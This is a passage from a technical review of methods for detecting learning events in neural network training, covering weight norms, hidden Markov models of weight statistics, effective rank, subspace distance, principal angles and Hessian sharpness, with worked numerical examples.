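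The norm curve can also bend when a network memorises its training data rather than when it generalises, so a search for norm curvature could easily miss the generalisation. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks without normalisation to add numbers modulo a prime. In one example, the norm peaked near step 340, while the network was memorising its training data, and then declined. In networks working modulo 59, the norm fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 while accuracy on unseen sums rose from 80 to 95 percent.

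They also rescaled all the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the norm at which networks usually generalised, and the time of generalisation stayed within about 15 percent of normal. When they instead held the total norm constant but let the norms of individual layers change, the networks still generalised, though with long delays at higher norms. So the size of the norm affected when these networks generalised, but they could generalise without a bend in the total norm.

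A change in norm that does not affect predictions can still destabilise training later. Li and colleagues show that halving the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples the landscape curvature in those directions. If the norm shrinks far enough, the usual step size becomes unstable and the loss spikes. A norm curve can therefore help monitor a run's stability even when it provides no information about new abilities.

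### Earlier uses of weight trajectories

The idea of using changes in the weights to decide when to test a model predates Mainali and Teixeira. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (Schürholt and Borth, 2020) addresses deployed models that continue to train, because testing them thoroughly after every update takes substantial resources. Schürholt and Borth trained 250 networks of each of two small designs to recognise handwritten digits and saved the weights after every pass through the data. Each network's weights followed a smooth path that stayed well apart from the others. Using only the distances between checkpoints, they could tell which ones belonged to the same network and, for the better of the two designs, recover about 70 percent of the checkpoints' order.

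They hypothesized that the curvature of the path and the length of each step along it might reveal a change in the data and so trigger a new test, but they did not check this. The curvature of the path also differs from norm curvature, since a path can turn while staying at the same distance from zero, as it does when it follows a circle centered on zero.

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, looked for changes in data more directly by training separate classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, then grouping the periods using only the classifiers' weights. Classifiers did better on other periods in their own group than on periods outside it. This advantage was modestly larger than the one from cutting the timeline into equal parts. Each period had its own separately trained network, so the result concerns changes in the data over time and not events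 within one training run.

### Hidden Markov models of weight statistics

Guan found the groups with a hidden Markov model. This kind of model assumes that a series of measurements comes from a system that moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. The model can combine many weight statistics, whereas norm curvature uses only one.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, applied this method to training runs. They calculated 14 statistics at each checkpoint, including norms, the means and variances of the weights, and summaries of the singular values. They put the statistics on a common scale and fitted the model to dozens of runs that differed only in their random seed. They chose the number of states using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra states.

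For addition modulo 113, the runs took different routes through the states. After memorisation, the fastest runs moved to a state with a norm 1.68 standard deviations lower. Slower runs went through states with a smaller drop (0.59) or a larger one (2.08). The share of time spent in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in when runs generalised, but this calculation used complete runs, so it was not a forecast. Adding normalisation and using smaller batches made the networks learn about 30 times faster and removed the alternative routes.

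A boundary between states is weak evidence of a learning event. The method divided each run into a series of states even for image classifiers that trained smoothly, with norms rising from one state to the next. All 40 runs went through the same states in the same order, and the time spent in each state barely predicted when a run would reach the target accuracy.

van der Wal and colleagues fitted five states to 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes. In the models with 160 million weights, the average changes of state came at steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000. Only the first falls in the range of steps 1,000 to 5,000, where earlier work had found induction heads and several other attention mechanisms forming. Two runs with 410 million weights later had loss spikes and sharp falls in test scores. Both had entered one state too early and failed to move on to the next, long before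 their scores fell. This is the most promising result here for monitoring, but it concerns failing runs, and there were only two. To predict a run's final score reliably, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, used the same 14 statistics and five states to test whether the order of the training text matters. They trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in three sorted orders. The models went through a shared sequence of states, and the order of the text mainly changed how long they spent in each. The learning-rate schedule was the same for every order, so the shared sequence could reflect the schedule as well as a common course of learning. Separating the two would require runs with different schedules.

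## Measuring effective rank and marginalised effective rank

Scaling all of a matrix's weights by the same factor changes its norm but not its effective rank, so a layer that shrinks evenly under weight decay does not cause a false alarm.

### Definition and a calculation by hand

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero. It counts a singular value of 0.001 as fully as one of 100. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version for signal processing that changes smoothly with the singular values:

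1. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
2. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p ln p.
3. Take the exponential, e^H.

At the end of training, the product matrix in the three-mode example has singular values 2, 1 and 0.5. Their shares of the sum are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, which contribute 0.320, 0.358 and 0.278 to the entropy. The entropy is therefore 0.956, and the effective rank is e^0.956, or about 2.60.

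The effective rank lies between 1, when the matrix has only one non-zero singular value, and the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal. A matrix of zeros has no effective rank because calculating the shares would mean dividing by zero. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the difference between the two ranks with a 4 × 4 matrix of correlations. Its ordinary rank stays at 4 unless the correlation is perfect, but its effective rank falls from 4 with no correlation to about 3.1 when neighbouring variables have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 1.5 at 0.9.

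Effective rank depends only on each singular value's share of their sum, so it can't distinguish growth from decay. If a matrix starts with singular values of 1, 1 and 1, its effective rank falls from 3 to 1.76 whether one value grows to 10 or two shrink to 0.1. Only growth suggests that the network has learned a new component, so it helps to plot the norm alongside effective rank.

### Other measures with the same name

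Researchers use "effective rank" for several formulas. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) lists seven. The table applies some of the common ones to the singular values 2, 1 and 0.5, where σ is a singular value and σ₁ is the largest.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | Number of non-zero σ | 3 |
| Effective rank, Roy and Vetterli | Exponential of the entropy of σ/Σσ | 2.60 |
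| Entropy version with squares | Exponential of the entropy of σ²/Σσ² | 1.95 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴ | 1.62 |
| Stable rank | Σσ²/σ₁² | 1.31 |
| Entropy alone | Entropy of σ/Σσ, without the exponential | 0.96 |

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls the participation ratio effective rank, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the entropy version with squares. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, uses the entropy without the exponential and divides it by the ordinary rank, which gives 0.32 here. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, also report a normalised effective rank but keep the exponential, which gives 0.87. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

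All these measures except the entropy itself agree when the non-zero singular values are equal. Otherwise, squaring the singular values gives the largest ones more influence, which can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. In the three-mode example, stable rank falls from 2.25 at step 1,520 to 1.31 at the end, which looks like a major simplification of the matrix. Over the same period, Roy and Vetterli's measure falls only from 2.87 to 2.60.

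### Weights or activations

Effective rank can describe a weight matrix or its activations, the vectors it produces from the input data. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) shows that, for a single matrix, the activations have exactly the same effective rank as the weights multiplied by the square root of Σ̂, where Σ̂ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. In the three-mode example, the final weights have singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 and an effective rank of 2.60. Multiplying these same weights by the square root of Σ̂ changes the singular values to 1.41, 1 and 0.71 and the effective rank to 2.89.

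Activations show which directions the data use, but the result depends on the inputs chosen. Ten input vectors can't produce an effective rank above ten, however many directions the matrix has. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) warns that a test batch with too little variety can make the rank appear to collapse. Activation measurements should therefore use the same varied inputs at every checkpoint.

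The effective rank of a model's weights is also not a reliable proxy for the effective rank of its activations. In 108 small language models, Kulkarni and colleagues found little correlation between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, and that of the final activation vectors. The rest of this section covers the effective rank of weights, which Mainali and Teixeira use and which can be computed without data.

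### Removing what the model has already learned

In the three-mode example, the network learns mode 1 first, then mode 2, then mode 3. The effective rank of the whole product matrix has only one clear dip, near step 95, when mode 1 dominates. As mode 2 grows, the effective rank rises to 2.06 near step 345 and then falls to 1.99 near step 490, a dip too small to notice in a noisy curve.

Mainali and Teixeira introduced marginalised effective rank to make the later modes visible. The calculation has four steps:

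1. Find the singular values of the matrix at each checkpoint.
2. Decide which component the network learned first, and delete its singular value.
3. Recalculate the shares of the remaining values and their effective rank.
4. Delete the component learned next, and repeat.

With mode 1 deleted, modes 2 and 3 start out equal, so the effective rank is 2. Mode 2 then grows faster and makes up most of the total, and the effective rank falls towards 1. When mode 2 levels off, mode 3 catches up and the effective rank rises again. A dip should therefore mark when the network learns one component.

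The bottom of the dip comes slightly late. It occurs when modes 2 and 3 are growing at the same percentage rate. By the logistic equation, a mode's percentage growth rate is (2/τ)(1 − a/a∞), and mode 3 is still so small that its rate is almost exactly 2/τ₃. The two rates are equal when

1 − a₂/a₂∞ = τ₂/τ₃ = 1/4,

that is, when mode 2 is 75 percent learned. This happens near step 400, 55 steps after the half-way point, and the effective rank is then about 1.06.

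The fall, however, starts early. By step 200 the curve has already dropped from 2 to 1.2, although mode 2 is only 5 percent learned. Effective rank depends on the ratio between modes, which changes long before either mode is large. This could give useful lead time, but the example has no noise.

The last component, mode 3, has no dip of its own, because deleting modes 1 and 2 leaves a single value, whose effective rank is always 1. When the network learns mode 3, the only sign is a rise in the other curves.

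### Why deleting the largest value goes wrong

Deleting the largest singular value at each checkpoint removes the component learned first only while that component is still the largest. In the solved model, the modes learned later end up larger. Mode 1 stops growing at 0.5, and mode 2 overtakes it at step 345, in the middle of the event that the curve is supposed to reveal. Mode 3 passes mode 1 near step 1,300 and mode 2 at step 1,520.

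| Step | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Effective rank, all modes | With mode 1 deleted | With the largest value deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 95 | 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 1.12 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 345 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 2.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 600 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2.01 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
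| 1,300 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 1,520 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.87 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| End | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

The mistake is hard to spot because the last two columns start and end at the same values and both dip. But after step 345 the final column no longer describes modes 2 and 3, and it peaks about 220 steps too early.

The timing error is larger for later modes. Suppose we add a mode 4 with variance 0.25 and delete two components. If we delete modes 1 and 2, mode 3's dip reaches its lowest point near step 1,740, when mode 3 is 75 percent learned. If we instead delete the two largest values, the dip reaches its lowest point at step 1,300, when mode 3 is 25 percent learned.

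Deleting the largest component would remove the one learned first in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, where the strongest correlation is learned fastest and ends up largest. Yunis found that large singular values also grow disproportionately in several non-linear networks, including a transformer. This makes deletion by size more plausible in those networks, but it does not show which component a particular attention head learned first. Mainali and Teixeira delete the component "assumed to have converged earliest" and do not explain how they identify it from one checkpoint to the next.

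### Following a mode by its direction

Each singular value comes with two directions, called singular vectors. The matrix takes an input along the direction v, stretches it by σ and sends it out along the direction u. These directions can identify a mode even when its size changes. Yunis compares a pair (u, v) at one checkpoint with a pair (u′, v′) at another by calculating

overlap = |u · u′| × |v · v′|.

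For vectors of length one, the overlap is 1 if both directions match and 0 if either pair is perpendicular. Yunis compares each checkpoint with the final one. To follow modes during training, one can compare each checkpoint with an earlier one and pair the components to maximise the total overlap. In the three-mode example, the largest component at step 300 has an overlap of 1 with the second-largest at step 400. Both are mode 1, so mode 1 is the component to delete.

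If two singular values are exactly equal, their directions are not unique. Any perpendicular pair in the plane those directions span is valid, and the software returns an arbitrary pair. The solved model has exact ties because its modes do not affect one another. In real training, singular values usually approach each other and then move apart without meeting. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives such a repulsion from the noise in training steps.

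During a near miss, the two components exchange directions. Suppose an off-diagonal entry of 0.05 couples modes 1 and 2. When both modes equal 0.5, the singular values are 0.55 and 0.45, and each direction lies halfway between the modes. The directions are noticeably mixed for about 55 steps. The larger singular value belongs to mode 1 before this period and to mode 2 afterwards.

Frequent checkpoints can make this problem worse. With a checkpoint every 5 steps, the larger component at each checkpoint closely resembles the larger component at the previous one, so the label "mode 1" stays with the larger component even after that component has become mode 2. The exchange is obvious if one checkpoint is at step 300 and the next is at step 400.

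A fixed reference avoids this. Once a mode's directions have settled, one can save u and v and remove those directions from every later matrix M:

M′ = (I − uuᵀ) M (I − vvᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The effective rank of M′ is then the marginalised effective rank, and it requires no matching of components between checkpoints. The method does depend on the directions staying put. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that once the singular vectors stop moving in a deep linear network, the equations involve only the singular values. Yunis found that the directions of the largest components settle first in image, speech and language networks, which is encouraging. If two modes have nearly equal singular values when one saves the directions, it is safer to save and remove them as a pair.

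In the solved model, we can avoid the crossings by including the input covariance, which turns the product pq into pΣ̂q. For long contexts, each singular value then becomes as, the fraction of the mode learned so far. Mode 1 stays ahead of mode 2, and mode 2 ahead of mode 3, until all three approach 1. A similar correction for a real attention head would need data and might not restore the order.

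### Noise from small singular values

A weight matrix usually has a few large singular values and many small ones, which partly reflect its random starting weights. The small ones can dominate the effective rank. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 500 of 0.1. The small values make up five-sixths of the total, so the effective rank is about 279.

Now suppose the network learns a second component, and one of the small values grows to 5. The effective rank would rise from 1 to 1.9 without the other small values, but with them it falls from 279 to 236, because those hundreds of values now make up a smaller share of the total. The participation ratio is less sensitive to small values and rises from 1.1 to 1.6.

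Noise also hides the early growth of a component. Thibeault and colleagues describe a large N × N matrix with independent random entries of variance 1/N, whose singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Adding a component of strength σ produces a separate singular value only when σ exceeds 1, and that value is σ + 1/σ. A component of strength 1.5, for example, appears at about 2.17. The early fall in the noiseless example, which began when mode 2 was only a few percent learned, could therefore disappear in a real matrix.

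One remedy is to calculate the effective rank only from singular values above a cut-off. Thibeault and colleagues list a rule that sets the cut-off for a square matrix at about 2.9 times the median singular value. In the example with 500 small values, this leaves only the value of 10 at first, and then the values of 10 and 5, so the effective rank rises from 1 to 1.9, as it should. But the rule assumes independent noise of equal variance, and training can change the small singular values too. It would be sensible to check whether a dip still appears with a higher and a lower cut-off.

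### Which matrices to measure

Yunis measures each weight matrix separately, while Mainali and Teixeira use the QK and OV products. The two approaches can give different results, and only the QK product reflects how the head compares tokens. For example, if the query and key matrices each have singular values 3 and 1, both have an effective rank of 1.75. If their strong directions line up, their product has singular values 9 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.38. If each strong direction meets a weak one, the product has singular values 3 and 3 and an effective rank of 2.

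Many current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so the comparison between two tokens also depends on how far apart they are. In these models, the plain QK product describes only tokens at the same position. To cover other distances, one would have to choose a few and insert the corresponding rotation between the query and key matrices.

Mainali and Teixeira average their curves for trained transformers over layers and matrices, which reduces noise but can hide a change in one head. If the effective rank of one of 12 heads falls from 40 to 10, the average falls by only 2.5. Several successive dips in the average could mean that one head learned several components or that several heads learned one each. The theory predicts successive dips within a single matrix, so testing it requires a curve for each head. Effective rank also depends on the optimiser. *Muon^p* (2026)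 reports that it fell slowly with Muon and much more sharply with a modified version, so a fall alone is not evidence of a learning event.

### Cost

Computing effective rank requires all of a matrix's non-zero singular values, and finding them takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the width of a square matrix. In a model with vectors of length 4,096, each head's QK matrix is 4,096 × 4,096. But if each head has queries and keys of length 128, at most 128 of the matrix's singular values are non-zero.

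One can therefore avoid decomposing the full matrix by writing the query weights as A₁R₁ and the key weights as A₂R₂, where A₁ and A₂ have perpendicular columns of length one and R₁ and R₂ are 128 × 128. The small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as the full QK product. *MLoRA* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying by a suitable matrix of perpendicular unit vectors leaves the non-zero singular values and the effective rank unchanged. The shortcut needs hundreds of times less arithmetic, and multiplying the small matrix's singular vectors by A₁ and A₂ recovers the directions needed for tracking.

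With 32 layers of 32 heads, the QK and OV products still require 2,048 small decompositions per checkpoint, which is practical at saved checkpoints but not at every training step.

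## Measuring when weight matrices settle on their final directions

Effective rank depends only on a matrix's singular values. If the singular vectors rotated, the matrix would respond to different inputs, but its effective rank would stay the same. Mainali and Teixeira therefore track the directions of the singular vectors separately, using subspace distance. They hypothesize that these directions settle before the singular values do. They report this order in small attention-only transformers, and report that directions settle late in grokking.

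### The definition and a simpler formula

For a matrix M(t) at step t and the final matrix M(∞), the subspace distance is

min over A of ‖A M(t) − M(∞)‖,

where A can be any square matrix. The idea is that A corrects any difference in size, so whatever remains must be a difference in direction. Mainali and Teixeira don't specify the norm; the calculations below use the square root of the sum of squared entries.

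We can solve for the best A directly. Each row of A M(t) is a weighted sum of the rows of M(t), and by choosing A we can get any weighted sum we like. The set of all these sums is the row space of M(t). The closest point in the row space to a given row of M(∞) is that row's perpendicular projection, so the part left over is the part outside the row space:

distance = ‖M(∞)(I − P)‖.

Here P is the projection onto the row space of M(t). It equals VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors of M(t) with nonzero singular values. Dividing the distance by ‖M(∞)‖ puts it between 0 and 1 and stops the largest matrices from dominating an average over heads.

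### A two-by-two example

Suppose the final matrix responds only to the first coordinate of its input, and the matrix at step t responds to a direction 30 degrees away:

M(∞) = [1, 0; 0, 0] and M(t) = [0.866, 0.5; 0, 0],

with semicolons separating the rows. The best A multiplies the first row of M(t) by 0.866, which gives (0.75, 0.433). This misses the target row (1, 0) by (0.25, −0.433), a vector of length 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.5, the sine of 30 degrees.

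Now change the bottom-right entry of M(t) from 0 to 0.001. The matrix becomes invertible, and A can be

[1.155, −577; 0, 0].

The product A M(t) is then exactly M(∞), so the distance is 0, even though the main direction of M(t) is still 30 degrees off. The large entry in A magnifies the negligible second row of M(t) enough to cancel the error in the first row.

### When the distance is uninformative

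The distance is also zero for any invertible M(t), because its row space contains every direction, including those of M(∞). A matrix of random starting weights is almost always invertible, so it would appear to have settled before training began. In Mainali and Teixeira's solved model, the product of the two weight matrices is invertible from the first step, so the distance would be zero throughout training even if the starting directions were wrong.

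The measure can be informative for matrices of low rank, such as those of single attention heads. In a transformer with vectors of length 128 and heads of size 32, each head's QK and OV products have rank 32 at most. A random head's row space covers a quarter of the dimensions and captures, on average, a quarter of the final matrix's squared norm. The relative distance therefore starts near √0.75, or 0.87, and can fall during training. Adding the OV matrices of four such heads can give a matrix of rank 128, for which the distance is zero again. Rounding errors can have the same effect, because they turn singular values that should be zero into tiny non-zero ones. The result then depends on the cut-off below which the software treats singular values as zero.

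Another problem is that A can completely correct the output directions, because the row space of the OV product normally depends only on the value weights. A head could read the right information, write it in entirely wrong directions and still have a distance of zero. Repeating the calculation on the transposed matrices tests the output directions.

The distance also gives more weight to large components. If the final matrix has singular values 10 and 1, a network that has found only the first direction has a relative distance of about 0.1. Someone watching the curve might conclude that the directions have nearly settled, even though the network has not yet found the second.

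### Keeping only the largest directions

The simplest fix is to keep the k largest singular values of each matrix and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, the distance for the altered two-by-two matrix is about 0.5 again, as it should be.

The result then depends on k. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) tracked the Hessian's directions of sharpest curvature in image classifiers with ten classes. The space spanned by the top ten directions changed little after about 100 steps, while the space spanned by the next ten kept changing throughout training. Yunis found a similar difference in weight matrices, so a large k would make the matrices appear to settle later.

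Keeping only the top k singular directions also makes the measure depend on the size of the singular values, which it was meant to exclude. In the three-mode example from the solved model, no direction ever moves, but mode 3 outgrows mode 1 near step 1,300. With k = 2, one of the two final directions is missing from the top-k subspace until that step and then enters all at once, which looks like a sudden settling of directions. Plotting the singular values around position k shows such crossings.

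Directions near the cut-off are also sensitive to noise. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) applies the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits the sine of the angle a direction can turn to roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalue. With a disturbance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 0.5, so noise alone could turn the direction by 30 degrees. It is therefore best to place the cut-off at a wide gap and keep k fixed during the run.

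### Principal angles

Principal angles compare two subspaces without regard to the sizes of the singular values. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the kth. For example, two planes that meet along a line have a first angle of zero, because they share the line, and a second angle equal to the tilt between them.

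Let V(t) and V(∞) hold the top k right singular vectors of the two matrices as columns. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives that the singular values of V(t)ᵀV(∞) are the cosines of the principal angles. The same calculation with the left singular vectors compares the output directions.

Gur-Ari and colleagues summarise the angles as an overlap,

(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k,

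which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes tilted by 30 degrees have an overlap of (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875. The average can hide one missing direction among many, so the largest angle is worth recording too. Its sine is another common distance between subspaces, as *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and in the two-by-two example it gives the same 0.5 as before.

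The overlap does not change when vectors rotate within the subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues sometimes saw individual Hessian directions turn quickly while the space they spanned barely moved. Yunis's method, which compares vectors one by one, would count this rotation as change. Principal angles work better when several singular values are close together, because their individual vectors are then poorly defined.

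Principal angles still require choosing k, the number of singular vectors to keep. Keeping every singular vector of an invertible matrix makes both subspaces the whole space, so every angle is zero.

### Subtracting the overlap expected by chance

Two random subspaces of dimension k in a space of m dimensions have an average overlap of k/m. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) uses this value when comparing the top 16 directions of two weight updates. The correction

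(overlap − k/m)/(1 − k/m)

gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. With 32 directions out of 128, chance alone gives an overlap of 0.25, so a measured overlap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2.

The chance baseline can be very high. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compared the top 89 of 128 directions in small networks with those at the end of training. They averaged the cosines without squaring them and got 0.775 for the untrained networks, almost the same as the 0.773 for random subspaces. When the networks began to generalise, the average was 0.837, only 28 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

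In wide models with small subspaces, the baseline overlap is close to zero. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-rank subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. An average of 80 degrees in such a model would therefore indicate much more agreement than chance produces, even though it would look like almost none.

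### Replacing the final checkpoint

Subspace distance needs M(∞), so a live run requires a substitute, such as the previous checkpoint. Overlap with that checkpoint can stay high while the directions are still drifting. If a direction turns steadily by 1 degree per checkpoint, every comparison gives an overlap of 0.9997, but after 90 checkpoints the direction is perpendicular to where it began. Comparing with several older checkpoints as well would reveal the drift.

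The learning rate also affects this comparison. A tenfold cut makes each step about ten times smaller, so successive checkpoints suddenly look alike. Yunis found a sharp change in the stability of directions midway through training an image classifier and attributed it to such a cut. Dividing the angle by the sum of the learning rates between the two checkpoints would roughly correct for this.

A low overlap can come from noise. *Momentum Stability and Adaptive Control in Stochastic Reconfiguration* (2026) compares the main directions of sampled matrices at successive steps of a different optimisation method, and finds higher overlaps with larger samples. In a training run, the overlap between checkpoints a few steps apart roughly indicates how much the directions jitter.

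Borrowing the final matrix from an earlier run is unlikely to work. Mehendale and Chopra found that the main directions of networks with different random starts overlapped no more than random subspaces did. The networks had still learned closely related solutions. After they rotated one network's internal activations, another network's output layer achieved 96 percent accuracy on them, up from 1 percent before the rotation.

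Yunis's experiments suggest a way to find out when training has fixed the final directions of a network's weight matrices. Yunis copied a partly trained network, continued training the copies separately, and compared their final singular vectors. Copies that split off late enough shared their top directions. Networks trained separately early on did not, even when they later received data in the same order. This method distinguishes the time when early training has fixed the final directions from the time when the weights reach them, but it requires training at least two copies to the end.

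Fine-tuning is easier in this respect because the pretrained weights are available from the first step. *GCPO* (2026) uses the main singular directions of these weights as a fixed reference for each update in reinforcement learning.

### The direction of the whole path

Other measures treat all the network's weights as one long vector θ and follow its path. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of checkpoints and plot the results as a grid. The average over the grid is 1 if the vector never changes direction and lower if it turns. They also measure two angles:

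- the angle between the current weights and the starting weights, seen from zero
- the angle between one update, θ(t) − θ(t − 1), and the next

The angle between successive updates can be large even when the weights barely change direction. If the weights move from (10, 0) to (10, 1) and back, the second update is 180 degrees from the first, but the weights never turn by more than 6 degrees.

Singh and colleagues found this combination in ResNet50, an image classifier trained for 90 passes through the data. The angle from the starting weights levelled off at about pass 30. The weights kept moving, but successive updates were mostly more than 90 degrees apart, so each partly undid the last. The learning rate fell tenfold at passes 30 and 60, and right after each cut the angles between updates dropped below 90 degrees. Because the first cut coincided with the levelling off, this run alone can't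 show how much of it came from the schedule. Without momentum and weight decay, the average similarity rose from 0.76 to 0.98 but accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower, so directions that settle quickly are not a sign of good training.

In the Pythia language models, the grid clearly shows the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still rising. The grid's average similarity increased with model size. In models with fewer than a billion weights, the query, key and value weights of the middle layers settled last. These measures need no test data, and all except the full grid's average can be computed during training. But, like a whole-model norm, they can hide a change in a single attention head.

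Xu follows the updates in more detail by stacking the most recent 10 to 30 of them as the rows of a matrix and finding its singular values and directions. This doesn't require the final weights. The calculation is small even for a large model, because the dot products between 10 updates fit in a 10 × 10 table. Xu looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and treats the directions above it as dominant. In a model with 51 million weights, the largest ratio was about 1.79, between the second and third values. In GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, it was only about 1.12, between the third and fourth. With a gap this small, noise could easily mix the third direction with the fourth.

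### Whether directions settle before sizes

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives some support to the idea that directions settle first. They trained a smaller image classifier for 160 passes through the data and, from a chosen pass onward, froze everything except the numbers that rescale and shift signals in its normalisation layers, about 0.5 percent of the weights. Freezing from the start gave an accuracy of only 54.8 percent, against 91.2 percent with full training. When they waited until about pass 40, accuracy came within 2 percentage points of full training. By then the weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with their final values, and rescaling was enough to achieve most of the remaining improvement.

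Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, report what looks like the opposite order in language models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. They computed the cosine similarity between each matrix and its final version, once for all the entries and once for the singular values alone. The singular values reached a similarity near 1 much sooner than the entries, which approached their final values gradually.

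The comparison favours the singular values, however, because they are all positive and sorted by size, so any two lists of them are fairly similar. In the three-mode example, the equal starting values already have a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the final values of 2, 1 and 0.5. Two unrelated random weight matrices have a similarity near zero. The researchers' other measure, the change in the normalised singular values from one step to the next, avoids this problem. In the smallest model, it peaked near 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps and then fell to about 0.0001 as the loss began to fall more slowly. But their theory links this change to the learning rate divided by the weight norm, so some of the decline would occur just because the weights grew.

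The two results can also both be true, because a similarity computed over all the entries of a matrix depends on every direction in it. A few large directions could settle early while hundreds of small ones keep turning. To test the order fairly, one would have to follow the same few components of a single head, compare both their angles and their sizes with the final matrix, and correct each measurement for its value at the start of training.

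## Measuring the curvature of the loss landscape

A loss curve records the loss only at the weights that training passed through. Landscape measures describe how the loss would change if the weights moved, so calculating them requires running more data through the model. They can change while the loss stays level, so they might detect learning events that the loss curve doesn't show. But they also depend on the learning rate and the size of the gradient, and both can change when the model learns nothing new.

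### Hessian sharpness

A landscape with two weights is enough to show how sharpness works. Take the loss

L = ½(20x² + y²),

which describes a valley that is steep along x and gentle along y. The slope along x is 20x, so it changes by 20 for every unit that x moves, while the slope along y changes by 1. The Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1, and the Hessian sharpness is 20.

In a real network, the sharpest direction usually involves many weights at once, and researchers find it with Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights θ move in direction v, approximately

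Hv ≈ [g(θ + hv) − g(θ)]/h

for a small distance h. Software can also calculate it exactly by differentiating a second time. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, note that the time and memory for one product grow only in proportion to the number of weights.

Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue:

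1. Choose a random direction v of length one.
2. Calculate Hv. Its length is the current estimate of the sharpness.
3. Divide Hv by its length to get a new v.
4. Repeat until the estimate settles.

In the example, starting along (1, 1) gives directions proportional to (20, 1), then (400, 1), then (8,000, 1), so v turns quickly towards x. If the eigenvalues were 20 and 19, the unwanted component would shrink by only 5 percent relative to the wanted one at each repetition, and would take about 90 repetitions to fall to 1 percent of it. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative near a saddle point. The sign of v · Hv shows whether it is positive or negative.

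Kalra and colleagues point out that the fast attention software used to train large language models, such as Flash Attention, typically doesn't compute second derivatives, so the exact calculation fails. The approximate formula needs only gradients, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors can be larger than the difference between them.

In 2019, Achille and colleagues studied critical learning periods, early stretches of training in which poor data can do lasting damage. They used the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter a model's predicted probabilities, and reported that networks lose "information plasticity" early on. Fernandez and colleagues connect this with a later finding that the set of largest weights in a network also stops changing early. This work concerns when a network's general organisation becomes fixed,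 rather than when it acquires particular abilities.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Sharpness limits how large the learning rate can be. In the two-weight example, a gradient step with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − 20η)x. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x crosses the valley but lands closer to the bottom. At η = 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary is η = 0.1, which is 2 divided by the sharpness, so a learning rate η is stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

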